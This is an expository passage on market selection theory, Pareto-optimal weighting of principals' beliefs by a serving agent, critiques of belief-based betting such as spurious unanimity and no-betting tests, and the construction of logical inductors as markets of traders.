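Other utility functions make the division of grain harder to calculate, but the planner's condition still determines who keeps any of it. The simplest proof assumes that each period's outcome is an independent draw with the same true probabilities, and that each trader holds some fixed belief about them. Blume and Easley define a trader's survival index as

s = ln β − D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. It is zero for a trader with correct beliefs and positive for everybody else. A trader vanishes if the amount the trader consumes tends to zero. The theorem is that, with probability 1, any trader vanishes whose index is lower than somebody else's.

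The proof compares the trader with the lower index, number 1, with a trader whose index is higher, number 2.

1. Rearranging the planner's condition gives the ratio of the marginal utilities, u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂), as (λ₂/λ₁) × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × p₂(h)/p₁(h).
2. Take the logarithm of this ratio and divide it by t. The part that comes from the starting weights is a constant divided by t, so it shrinks to zero. By the law of large numbers, the part that comes from the likelihoods tends to D₁ − D₂. The whole expression tends to s₂ − s₁, which is positive.
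3. The ratio of marginal utilities therefore grows without limit. The second trader's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because that trader can never get more than the bounded total supply. So the first trader's marginal utility must grow without limit, which happens only if that trader's grain dwindles to nothing.

Risk attitudes affect how fast the loser's consumption falls but not who loses. The second step also shows that the starting weights don't affect the long-run outcome, as long as they are positive. A trader with a higher index than all the others ends up with everything, even after starting with a millionth of the wealth.

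Since the index adds patience to accuracy, either can make up for a lack of the other. The table compares three traders when a fair coin decides each period's outcome.

| Believed chance of heads | Discount factor | ln β | Divergence | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.96 | −0.04082 | 0 | −0.04082 |
| 0.57 | 0.97 | −0.03046 | 0.00990 | −0.04036 |
| 0.58 | 0.97 | −0.03046 | 0.01297 | −0.04343 |

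The trader who believes heads has probability 0.57 is wrong but has the highest index, so the trader with correct beliefs vanishes. The trader who believes 0.58 is just as patient but slightly too inaccurate, and also vanishes. In the long run the market prices heads at 0.57, because the other traders have too little wealth to move the price. The 0.57 trader wins because it is patient and saves more, giving up grain now for grain later. Its bets on the coin lose money on average to the trader who knows the truth.

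The example also shows that the long-run outcome can take a very long time to emerge. With logarithmic utility, the trader who puts the probability at 0.57 gains on the correct trader at an average rate that doubles the odds between them about every 1,500 periods. At first, luck in the coin tosses moves the odds much more than this trend does. The trend becomes as large as the typical effect of luck only after about 90,000 periods.

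Blume and Easley deduce that if only one trader has the highest index, prices converge to that trader's beliefs. An earlier conference draft, *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), has "minimal" index in this corollary, but the proof requires "maximal", as in the 2008 survey.

When two traders tie for the highest index, neither settles into a stable share. Suppose two traders are equally patient and equally wrong about a fair coin, with one believing that it lands heads with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Each head multiplies the first trader's odds against the second by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, heads may easily lead or trail by 100, which puts the odds at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for or against the first trader. If the tosses continue forever, each trader comes arbitrarily close to owning everything and then loses it again, infinitely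 often. A party that predicts exactly as well as its rival therefore has no guarantee of keeping its starting share at any particular time.

With four or more possible outcomes, a trader who ties for the highest index may still vanish. Blume and Easley prove that this happens to a trader whose beliefs lie strictly between those of the other tied traders, in a precise geometrical sense. Whichever outcomes happen to occur more often, one of the traders with more extreme beliefs has bet more heavily on them. Even a trader with correct beliefs can vanish this way if the others are patient enough to offset their errors.

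### Traders who learn

The planner's condition allows traders to revise their beliefs, as real traders do. The likelihood p(h) is the product of the probabilities that a trader gave to each outcome just before it occurred, so it reflects the trader's forecasts however they were made. Blume and Easley show that any rule for turning past observations into forecasts corresponds to some set of beliefs held from the start.

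A learner who starts with a range of hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule will, under mild conditions, discover the truth if it lies within that range. Such a learner drives out an equally patient trader who stays wrong by a fixed amount. When two Bayesian learners both discover the truth, who keeps their wealth depends on how fast each one learns. Blume and Easley cite a statistical result for a learner who has to estimate d unknown numbers. After t periods, the learner's total log-likelihood falls behind that of someone who knew the truth all along by roughly (d/2) × ln t, plus terms that stay bounded.

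If one learner has to estimate one number and another has to estimate two, then after t observations the odds have shifted in favor of the first by a factor of about the square root of t. After 10,000 observations that factor is about 100, apart from the effects of luck and the learners' priors. The second learner's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero even though both learners end up with the right answer. For the same reason, a trader with a broad prior loses share to a rival whose narrower prior includes the truth, but wins if the narrower prior excludes it. A trader with a fixed error loses much faster than the second learner, because the odds against such a trader grow exponentially.

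*Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) tests the market selection hypothesis in a richer model, where traders differ in their beliefs, information, methods of learning, patience and aversion to risk, and some judge their own consumption against a standard set by others. The hypothesis still largely holds.

All these traders ignore what prices reveal about other people's beliefs. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) instead studies traders whose forecasts are a fixed mixture of their own opinion and the market's forecast. If at least two traders err in opposite directions and give enough weight to the market's forecast, they all keep some wealth in the long run, and the market's forecast becomes more accurate than any single trader's opinion.

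### Smaller bets

Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, find a similar effect when traders bet cautiously. In one of their simulations, an event has a 60 percent chance, and one trader believes the chance is 30 percent while the other believes it is 80 percent. If both bet the full Kelly amount, the second trader, whose belief is more accurate, ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at 0.8. If each stakes only a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survive. On average, the first then holds about 40 percent of the wealth and the second about 60 percent, and the average price is about 0.6, the true chance.

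This happens because, as Beygelzimer and colleagues show, a trader who stakes a fraction of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the trader's own and the market price. When the trader who believes in 0.3 is almost ruined, the price is close to 0.8. Staking a hundredth of the Kelly amount is then equivalent to a full Kelly bet on a belief of 0.795, which is closer to the truth than 0.8, so the trader's wealth starts to grow again. With full Kelly bets, the same trader would bet on 0.3, which is further from the truth than 0.8 by the measure that determines wealth growth, and would keep losing.

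Kets and colleagues prove the result for full Kelly bets, but the claim about very small bets is a conjecture that their simulations support. The conjecture also describes a different policy from the one in Critch's theorem, because parties that bet less give up Pareto optimality for a better chance that an inaccurate party survives.

### Missing markets

An accurate trader can take wealth from an inaccurate one only if they can bet on what they disagree about. In an incomplete market some bets are unavailable, and Blume and Easley give an example in which the inaccurate trader's share of the wealth keeps growing. Two traders can save only by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. The first trader knows this, but the second is sure that the asset triples their money. With the utility functions and discount factors in the example, the first saves a quarter of each period's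 wealth and the second saves three eighths.

Both earn the same return on what they save, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the other trader's grows by a factor of 1.5 each period. If they start with equal wealth, the trader with correct beliefs has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth after ten periods. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it isolates the cause, which is that the trader with correct beliefs cannot bet against the optimist's forecast. In a similar example with less extreme beliefs, adding a security that pays out in only one of the two states allows that bet, and the optimist's share of wealth then shrinks toward zero.

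Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that the problem is general. When a market has too few securities, a trader with some kinds of false beliefs makes exactly the same trades as a trader with true beliefs. For instance, if traders can bet only on whether it will rain tomorrow, a trader who is badly wrong about whether the rain will fall in the morning or the evening loses no money as a result. They also construct cases in which a trader who is both wrong and less patient than a rival with correct beliefs survives and permanently affects prices.

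According to Blume and Easley, Sandroni found that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs keep an advantage even when markets are incomplete. But no simple index predicts which traders will survive in every incomplete market.

Some traders may also be barred from securities that exist, as when a pension fund's rules forbid it to hold risky bonds. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, prove that a trader with wrong beliefs can survive if the more accurate traders face tighter limits on what they may trade. In an extreme case, each trader has a pair of outcomes on which nobody else can trade, and all of them survive, whatever their beliefs and however impatient they are. Opening the market to help excluded traders can harm them, because a trader who gains access to new securities vanishes unless their beliefs about the newly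 tradable outcomes are at least as accurate as those of the traders already there.

Guerdjikova and Quiggin argue that limits of this sort explain why badly informed traders do not disappear from real markets. Their results are consistent with the theorem about Pareto-optimal policies, because traders in a restricted market usually fail to reach a Pareto-optimal division, so the planner's condition need not hold. But the examples raise doubt about whether the parts of a real mind resemble traders in a complete market. If one part alone controls some kind of decision and never has to stake that control on a forecast, it may make errors without losing bargaining weight.

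### Growing economies and other preferences

The third step of the proof needs a bound on the total supply. In an economy that grows without limit, the winner's marginal utility can also fall toward zero, and the shape of the utility functions then matters. For traders whose utility is a power of consumption, cᵟ/δ, Blume and Easley derive a new index,

s + δ × (growth rate of the logarithm of total supply).

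Logarithmic utility corresponds to δ = 0. Suppose that supply grows by 3 percent each period, that a trader with logarithmic utility knows the coin is fair, and that an equally patient trader with δ = 0.5 believes the probability of heads is 0.57. The second trader loses 0.0099 per period through inaccuracy but gains 0.0148 from growth, so this trader's share of the grain tends to 100 percent. The planner's weight on the second trader still shrinks relative to the first trader's, as Bayes' rule requires. The second trader's share grows anyway because this trader's marginal utility declines more slowly, so when grain is plentiful, more of it still benefits the second trader but adds almost nothing to the first trader's utility.

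The same would happen in an economy without uncertainty, so the cause is the traders' willingness to shift consumption over time rather than their attitude to risk. In the standard model, a single number sets both. Economists also use recursive preferences, which let a trader dislike risk strongly and still be quite willing to wait. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) analyzes an economy with two types of such agents. When risk aversion is higher than in the standard model for the same willingness to shift consumption over time, the less accurate agents dominate in the long run, or both types coexist, over broad ranges of plausible parameter values. QuantEcon's lecture on this work, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, attributes the difference from the standard model to the separation of risk aversion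 from willingness to shift consumption over time.

*Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) offers a way to compare such cases by assigning each trader an effective discount factor and effective beliefs. The discount factor reflects how the trader actually moves consumption between dates, and the beliefs reflect how the trader moves it between outcomes. Survival depends on these two quantities rather than on stated patience and opinions. A trader with true opinions can therefore lose by betting as if those opinions were false, like the trader in the 1992 model who put 69 percent of the stake on an event with a 60 percent chance.

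Recent work also models selection without utility functions. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In its model, whether imperfectly rational traders persist depends on how they and rational traders affect each other's returns, and on the difference in the frictions the two groups face. Blume and Easley criticized such models in 2008, arguing that replicator dynamics describe imitation only under special and unlikely assumptions. The planner's condition has a firmer basis because it assumes only Pareto optimality and that each trader's utility adds up over time.

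## Whether each party has reason to accept the bets

Under a Pareto-optimal policy, the agent moves weight between the parties by a rule they accepted at the start. The parties place no bets of their own, unlike traders in a market, who bet because they expect to profit. Critch's theorem implies that no other rule would be better for all the parties, but it does not show that each party, or an outsider who cares about them all, has good reason to want this one.

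### Control in proportion to probability

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's case for such a rule starts with a single bettor who has $100 and thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. A stranger offers to take bets of any size on either side at even odds. Betting everything on heads gives the highest expected wealth, $120, but leaves the bettor with nothing if the coin lands tails. Garrabrant suggests imagining two future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, and treating them as the owners of $60 and $40. Each bets all its money on the outcome it will see. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the money on heads, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

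A second bettor also has $100 but thinks tails is 90 percent likely. By the same reasoning, this bettor puts $90 on tails and $10 on heads, a net bet of $80 on tails. The coin lands heads, so the first bettor now has $120 and the second has $20. Their wealth, which started equal, is now in a ratio of 6 to 1, the same as the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads.

Garrabrant then adds Marge, who has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. Marge's probability of tails is 65 percent, the average of the other two's 40 and 90 percent, so Marge bets a net $60 on tails. The other two together also bet a net $60 on tails. After heads comes up, Marge has $140, and so do the other two combined. Marge now thinks the first bettor is six times as likely to be right as the second, which puts the chance of heads at 53 percent, and bets a net $8 on heads. The other two bet $24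 on heads and $16 on tails, which is also a net $8 on heads. The pair can therefore be regarded as either two agents or one agent with two hypotheses.

If the likeliest hypothesis controls everything, the two bettors and Marge get very different results. The first bettor stakes $100 on heads and the second stakes $100 on tails, so their bets cancel out, while Marge stakes all $200 on tails and loses it. Garrabrant compares this policy to majority rule and the other to proportional representation. Under majority rule, a group has to be careful about whom it admits, since one new member may change how the whole bloc votes.

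The contrast is sharper after ten tosses. A bettor who always stakes everything on heads then has an expected wealth of $619 but only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money. The Kelly bettor's expected wealth is only $148, but they will have $122 if six of the ten tosses land heads. Garrabrant would accept staking everything if the lucky self could share its winnings with the unlucky ones, but it cannot.

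If the stranger's odds are worse, the two selves can gain by cooperating. Suppose a winning bet pays a profit of only 95 cents per dollar staked. Staking $60 on heads and $40 on tails leaves $117 after heads and $78 after tails. A single bet of $17.89 on heads also leaves $117 after heads, but $82.11 after tails. Garrabrant has the selves choose this bet by Nash bargaining. This selects the option with the highest product of the selves' gains, each raised to the power of that self's share, which is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth.

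Nash bargaining is more favorable to a small party than the rule in Critch's theorem, which maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If two parties have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and each values land in proportion to its area, Nash bargaining gives the second party 10 of the 100 acres, while the weighted sum gives it none. Garrabrant's argument therefore supports how the weights change in the theorem more strongly than how the agent uses them.

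### A gain for the group that a member may refuse

In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Abram Demski accepts that the transfers of weight amount to Kelly betting but finds this odd behavior for a self-interested party. Demski had argued in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that a single bettor has good reason to follow the Kelly rule mainly if the utility of money is roughly its logarithm. One example is someone who needs $5 for the bus and for now cares about nothing else. With $2.50, this person should accept a fair double-or-nothing bet, because $2.50 is as useless as no money, even though the Kelly stake on a fair bet is zero. Someone with exactly $5 should refuse even a favorable bet.

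Bargaining weight is often like the bus fare, because the outcome can change sharply at a threshold, such as 1/3 or 2/3 in the cake example. Suppose Alice's weight is 0.35 and she and Bob nearly agree about the next cake. Alice thinks the chance of red is 55 percent, and Bob thinks it is 50 percent. A red cake would raise her weight to 0.37, and the robot would still cut the cake in half. A green cake would lower her weight to 0.326, just under 1/3, and Bob would get the whole cake. Alice can only lose from this bet. Her expected utility falls from 20 to 11, while Bob's rises from 20 to 25.

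The weighted total still goes up, from 20 to 20.1, so the theorem's rule makes the transfer. Demski concludes that the parties are betting altruistically, for the common good. Demski likens the weights to exchange rates, which determine how much of one party's utility the agent will give up for another's. The parties do not spend weight to get things done, as they would spend money.

Demski's remark that the exchange is best for everyone is too strong, however. Always cutting the cake in half is also Pareto-optimal in this example, because it maximizes the weighted total if the two start with equal weights, so Alice can refuse the transfer without proposing anything wasteful. Her objection is to the starting weight of 0.35, which the theorem does not determine.

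### Why smaller stakes break the match with Bayes' rule

If Garrabrant's two bettors staked only half the Kelly amount, they would hold $110 and $60 after heads, a ratio of 1.8 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. A comment under *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* explains that if everybody scales down by the same fraction, the first round's market price is still right, but the weights then change too little and later decisions go wrong. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two bettors should now give heads a probability of 53 percent, but the average of their beliefs, weighted by what they hold after half-sized bets, is only 42 percent.

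Garrabrant describes a half-Kelly bettor as two agents with equal wealth, one who bets on the bettor's own opinion and one who defers to the market and does not bet. After heads, the first bettor's betting half has grown from $50 to $60, and the deferring half still has $50. Bayes' rule would keep this split, because heads had a probability of 0.6 in the bettor's own opinion and 0.5 in the market's. But the half-Kelly bettor resets both halves to $55 before the next toss, which moves $5 from the betting half to the deferring half even though the betting half's opinion was more accurate.

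Garrabrant thinks this subsidy can be sensible for people who distrust their own reasoning. The same subsidy kept the inaccurate trader in the market in simulations by Kets and colleagues.

### Spurious unanimity

Another objection applies even to bets that every party wants. Alice and Bob prefer the bet on the cake's color to an even split only because they disagree about the color, and they can't both be right. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious because the people share a preference but not the reasons for it.

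Mongin's example is a bridge from a poor country with old traditions to a richer, fast-growing neighbor. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra traffic and convenience. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the citizens agree, and they do. Mongin holds that their agreement gives the organization no reason to build it.

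The argument is that an observer who ranks one option above another on society's behalf needs a reason, and a bare preference is not one. If the observer may consider only the citizens' preferences and their reasons for them, and those reasons conflict, the citizens' agreement does not oblige the observer either to build the bridge or to refuse. Mongin stresses that the argument does not depend on anyone being irrational.

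Such cases are easy to produce. Suppose two people rank two outcomes in opposite ways, and the first thinks some event is more likely than not while the second thinks it is less likely than not. One plan brings about the first person's preferred outcome if the event happens and the second person's if it doesn't. Both people will prefer this plan to the reverse. Mongin shows that under Leonard Savage's standard axioms for expected utility, any difference in beliefs is enough to construct a suitable event.

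For instance, suppose one person gives rain a 12 percent chance and the other gives it 10 percent. They also have a spinner that both consider fair, with 44 percent of its dial painted blue. Consider the event that it rains or, if it stays dry, that the spinner lands on blue. The first person gives this a 50.7 percent chance and the second gives it 49.6 percent, so both would accept a bet on it.

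The duel between two overconfident gentlemen is another case of spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues, who devised it in 2004, compare it to Howard Raiffa's 1968 problem about a panel of experts. The experts may all prefer one option even though their average probabilities and average utilities favor another, and Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide. Similarly, Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but at their average probability of red, 50 percent, the bet is worth 15 to each of them and the even split is worth 20.

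### Tests that discount bets

Refusing every trade between people who disagree would rule out much useful cooperation. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give the example of a computer scientist whose start-up will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but will not risk her own money. An investor who puts the chance at 30 percent supplies the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if they agreed on any chance above one in six.

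Under their no-betting criterion, a change is therefore an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is some single set of beliefs under which they would all prefer it. The start-up meets both conditions, but the bet on the cake fails the second, because Alice would prefer it to an even split only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

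Under this criterion, the bet is still allowed but doesn't count as an improvement on the even split, so a robot that always cuts the cake in half is no longer making a mistake. If one accepts this criterion, the theorem shows only that an agent may, rather than must, shift its weights.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove that trades that fail the second test leave people open to exploitation. A bookmaker who learns that Alice and Bob accepted the bet can infer that each gives their own color a probability above 2/3. The bookmaker can then sell Alice a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the cake is red, and sell Bob a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it is green. Both expect to profit, but the bookmaker collects $1.20 and pays out $1.

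The test's verdict depends on which possibilities the description of the problem includes, a weakness the 2014 paper acknowledges. Suppose two people bet because each is certain of a different outcome. If the description includes a third outcome that both consider impossible but in which both would gain handsomely, the bet passes, because a belief that gives this outcome enough weight makes the bet look good for both. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, add that the criterion may be too narrow for people who do not reason with a single set of probabilities.

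Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a stricter standard in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. They start from a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Stiglitz was 90 percent sure that it was, while Wilson gave that a 10 percent chance. They bet $100, even though they had to cut the pillow open to settle the bet and the winner had to spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to gain $35 and, by the same beliefs, expected the other to lose $85. Whoever was right, together they would be $50 poorer.

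Brunnermeier and colleagues call an arrangement belief-neutral inefficient if, under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, some alternative is better for one party and no worse for the others. The alternative can be different for each average. The bet on the cake is inefficient by this standard. If the chance of red is 90 percent, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the color and give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and half of it otherwise, which is worth 27 to Alice and 6 to Bob. If the chance is 50 percent, splitting the cake evenly is better for both. A similar alternative exists for every probability in between.

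This calculation counts against the idea that the parties bet altruistically. By Alice's own beliefs, the bet raises her utility from 20 to 27 and cuts Bob's from 20 to 3. If she cared about Bob as much as about herself and trusted her beliefs, she would cut the cake in half, and by the same reasoning so would Bob. The bet serves the common good only if one measures each person's good by their own expectations, including the mistaken ones.

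### The case for letting each party judge

Defenders of the bets reply that Pareto optimality is a standard for choosing a policy before the evidence arrives, when nobody knows who is wrong. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, imagines two investors who know that they disagree and can't both profit, but still want to trade. If the trade harms no third party, Duffie sees no good reason to stop them.

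Duffie also argues that observing people's choices cannot distinguish their beliefs from their tastes. Alice acts as though red has a 90 percent chance. She would make the same choices if she thought red and green equally likely but cared 1.8 times as much about cake when the result is red and 0.2 times as much when it is green. The bet would again be worth 27 to her, since half of 1.8 × 30 is 27. On this description, neither Alice nor Bob has made a mistake, and their trade is as sensible as swapping an apple for a banana.

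A comment under *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* proposes a similar reading, in which a party's beliefs represent how much it cares about each possible future. On this reading, a party loses weight because it cared less about the future that happened, not because it made a mistake.

Gilboa and colleagues anticipated this reply. They grant that the two descriptions fit the same choices but point out that people treat beliefs and tastes differently. Someone planning to retire to Greenland might ask an expert how much the island will warm, and people criticize a bet for its unreasonable odds, but they rarely call a preference for apples incorrect. New information normally changes beliefs but not tastes. The theorem relies on this distinction, because each principal's beliefs change with the evidence while the utility function stays fixed.

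Another defense of the bets concerns consistency. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs. If the regulator accepts several unrelated trades of this kind, it must also accept them all together. If it accepts two unrelated trades together, it must accept either one alone. The paper proves that only a regulator who permits everything can meet all three conditions.

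Pareto optimality judged by each party's own beliefs looks weak as a claim about what is good for people, given the duel and pillow cases, but it is much stronger as a condition for getting people to cooperate. Critch worries that parties who cannot agree on a shared system will build separate ones that compete, which between nations could mean an arms race. Each party will decide whether to join a shared system using its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. This defense has little force for the parts of a single mind, because they never had the option of staying out.

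### When the loser can leave

If the cake is green, the bet gives Alice nothing, while an even split would give her 20. Bob would lose 10 by switching to an even split, so he will not agree to it, and Alice can gain only by breaking the agreement. If either of them can force an even split after seeing the color, whoever loses the bet will always do so. The bet then never pays out, and each of them expects 20 from the start instead of 27.

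Suppose that a party who leaves after seeing the color gets something worth v, where v is between 0 and 20. To keep the loser from leaving, the robot can promise to cut the cake in half with probability v/20 and otherwise give it all to the winner. The loser then expects v and the winner expects 30 − v/2. Before the cake appears, each party expects

0.9 × (30 − v/2) + 0.1 × v = 27 − 0.35v.

If leaving is worth 5, each party expects 25.25. The better the loser's alternative, the less the parties can stake and the less they both gain from their disagreement.

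The agreement becomes more likely to break down over a long series of bets. A party whose weight has shrunk almost to nothing loses little by leaving, and it may gain much if it can still build its own system. The contract that Critch and Russell assume would hold only if the principals could prevent one another from altering the agent or withdrawing their resources once the evidence starts to come in.

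### Sharing information instead of betting

Some disagreements are better resolved by sharing evidence than by betting. Suppose Alice and Bob at first thought red and green equally likely, and then each got a tip from an independent source that is right 90 percent of the time. Alice's source said red and Bob's said green. They would then have the same beliefs as in the cake example. If they share this evidence, the tips cancel out, both return to 50 percent, and both prefer to cut the cake in half.

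The parties may turn down the bets without sharing their evidence. Duffie cites a theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey that two traders will not trade if it is common knowledge that they differ only in their information. Bob's eagerness to bet on green is evidence for green. The theorem about Pareto-optimal policies requires lasting disagreements, which must therefore come from different priors or from errors in reasoning. Brunnermeier and colleagues attribute them mainly to errors in reasoning, since overconfident people read too much into their own evidence.

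Combining people's conclusions can give the wrong answer when combining their evidence would give the right one. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls, put it back, and tell an observer which of two events they think more likely. Suppose that 90 percent of the balls are black and the question is whether the two draws differed in color. Someone who drew a white ball will think it 90 percent likely that they did. If both people report that the colors probably differed, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the colors were certainly the same.

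*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) finds a related fault in the earlier proposal that society should follow unanimous preferences only where people agree on the probabilities. That rule can require a choice that everyone would reject after pooling their private information. An agent that serves several parties should therefore learn their evidence as well as their conclusions.

### Misreporting beliefs

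Both sharing and betting depend on honest reports, but under the theorem's rule a party can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and that Alice, who believes red is 90 percent likely, claims to think it is 50 percent likely. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight becomes 0.36 instead of 0.1, so the robot cuts the cake in half. Her expected utility by her true beliefs is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob's drops to 18 by his. Bob can do the same to her. The table gives Alice's expected utility first and Bob's second, each by their true beliefs.

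| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims 50 percent | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice and Bob each do better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, they end up with the even split they had hoped to improve on. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

Alice's lie lowers her weight after a red cake, as the conference reviewer expected, but her weight stays above 2/3, which is enough to get her the whole cake. In effect, she gives up weight she doesn't need if the cake is red, as she expects, in exchange for protection if it isn't.

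A party's incentive to lie depends on how its utility varies with its weight. If its weight is small and its utility is the logarithm of that weight, reporting honestly is very nearly its best option. If its utility is proportional to its weight, it gains most in expectation by claiming to be certain of whichever outcome it thinks its rivals underrate the most. It would then lose all its weight if a different outcome occurred.

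An agent can avoid this problem by not asking the parties for their beliefs. The second part of the no-betting test requires knowing only their utilities, and Gilboa and colleagues mention that tests based on beliefs may be open to manipulation. A robot that always cut the cake in half would give Alice and Bob 20 each, as much as they get from the more elaborate rule if both lie.

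## Reasoners built as markets of traders

A market can reward a party for working out the right answer before others do, while Critch's theorem provides no such reward. A trader who is right early makes a profit, however it formed its opinion. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch et al., 2016) describes a reasoner whose probabilities are the prices in an internal market.

"Logical Induction" develops a theory of uncertainty about logical facts, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone can settle that question by calculating, without observing anything new, whereas finding out how a coin landed requires looking. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including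 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

### Sentences as shares

In the internal market, a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents therefore represents a probability of 30 percent. A theorem prover runs alongside the market and slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The reasoner's task is to price sentences accurately long before the prover settles them.

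A trader is a program that produces a set of buy and sell orders each day, and the orders may depend on all the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader that can do basic arithmetic might buy four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents and sell three shares in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents. These trades cost it a net $3.45, and it will be owed $4.

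Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then. After day 10 it gains 50 cents a day without risk, so its total profit grows without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation to fit such cases. On any day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that the sentences proved so far do not rule out. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

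A trader can exploit a market without owning a share in a provable sentence. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true but can never show which. A trader that buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents a share, pays $5 for holdings that must be worth at least $10.

Many properties follow from this one criterion. Prices must settle down, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 each time. If no efficient program can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, since a trader could profit from any lasting bias. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper, lists twelve requirements for good reasoning about logic. The researchers designed logical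 inductors to meet only two of them, that a computer can run the method and that no efficient trader can exploit it. The other ten followed from those two.

### How the algorithm sets prices and limits losses

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. It simulates a growing number of traders and, each day, looks for prices at which their combined orders cancel out.

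Suppose one trader's rule is to buy 10 × (0.7 − p) shares in a sentence at price p, and another's is to buy 20 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. At 50 cents, the first buys two shares and the second sells two, so 50 cents is the day's price. If the traders would be net buyers at every price below $1, as they might be for a proved theorem, the price goes to $1, where buying can no longer make a profit.

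Such prices might not exist if orders could jump suddenly. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever its price was under 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so its orders would never be zero. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then place no order at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, extends this to many sentences at once. The algorithm finds approximate prices by brute-force search and lets the combined crowd gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or at most $1 in total.

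Even with this limit on the crowd, a single trader could still win unlimited amounts if the others had no limit on their losses. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget and shrinks any order that could push the trader's losses past that budget in a still-possible outcome. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good strategy needs, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

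Suppose a trader buys one share a day, each in a new claim of a type that always turns out to be provable. Other traders hold the price at 40 cents, and the prover settles the first three claims on day 4. The table shows how much money two copies of the trader would have if every claim still open turned out to be false.

| Day | Copy with a $1 budget | Copy with a $2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | $2.00 |
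| 1 | $0.60 | $1.60 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 3 | $0, after buying half a share | $0.80 |
| 4 | $2.50, with no further trading | $3.40, after buying a fourth share |

The smaller copy ends with a profit of $1.50, but the algorithm bars it from trading again because its full orders would have exceeded its budget before the proofs arrived. The larger copy keeps trading. If a trader's possible losses have any limit, at least one of its copies has a budget that never restricts it.

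The algorithm adds one trader per day from a list of every efficiently computable trader, so the kth trader starts on day k. It earns nothing from claims the prover settled before then, even if its rule would have priced them correctly. The algorithm also multiplies the orders of the kth trader's budget-b copy by 2^(−k−b), so later traders start with less influence.

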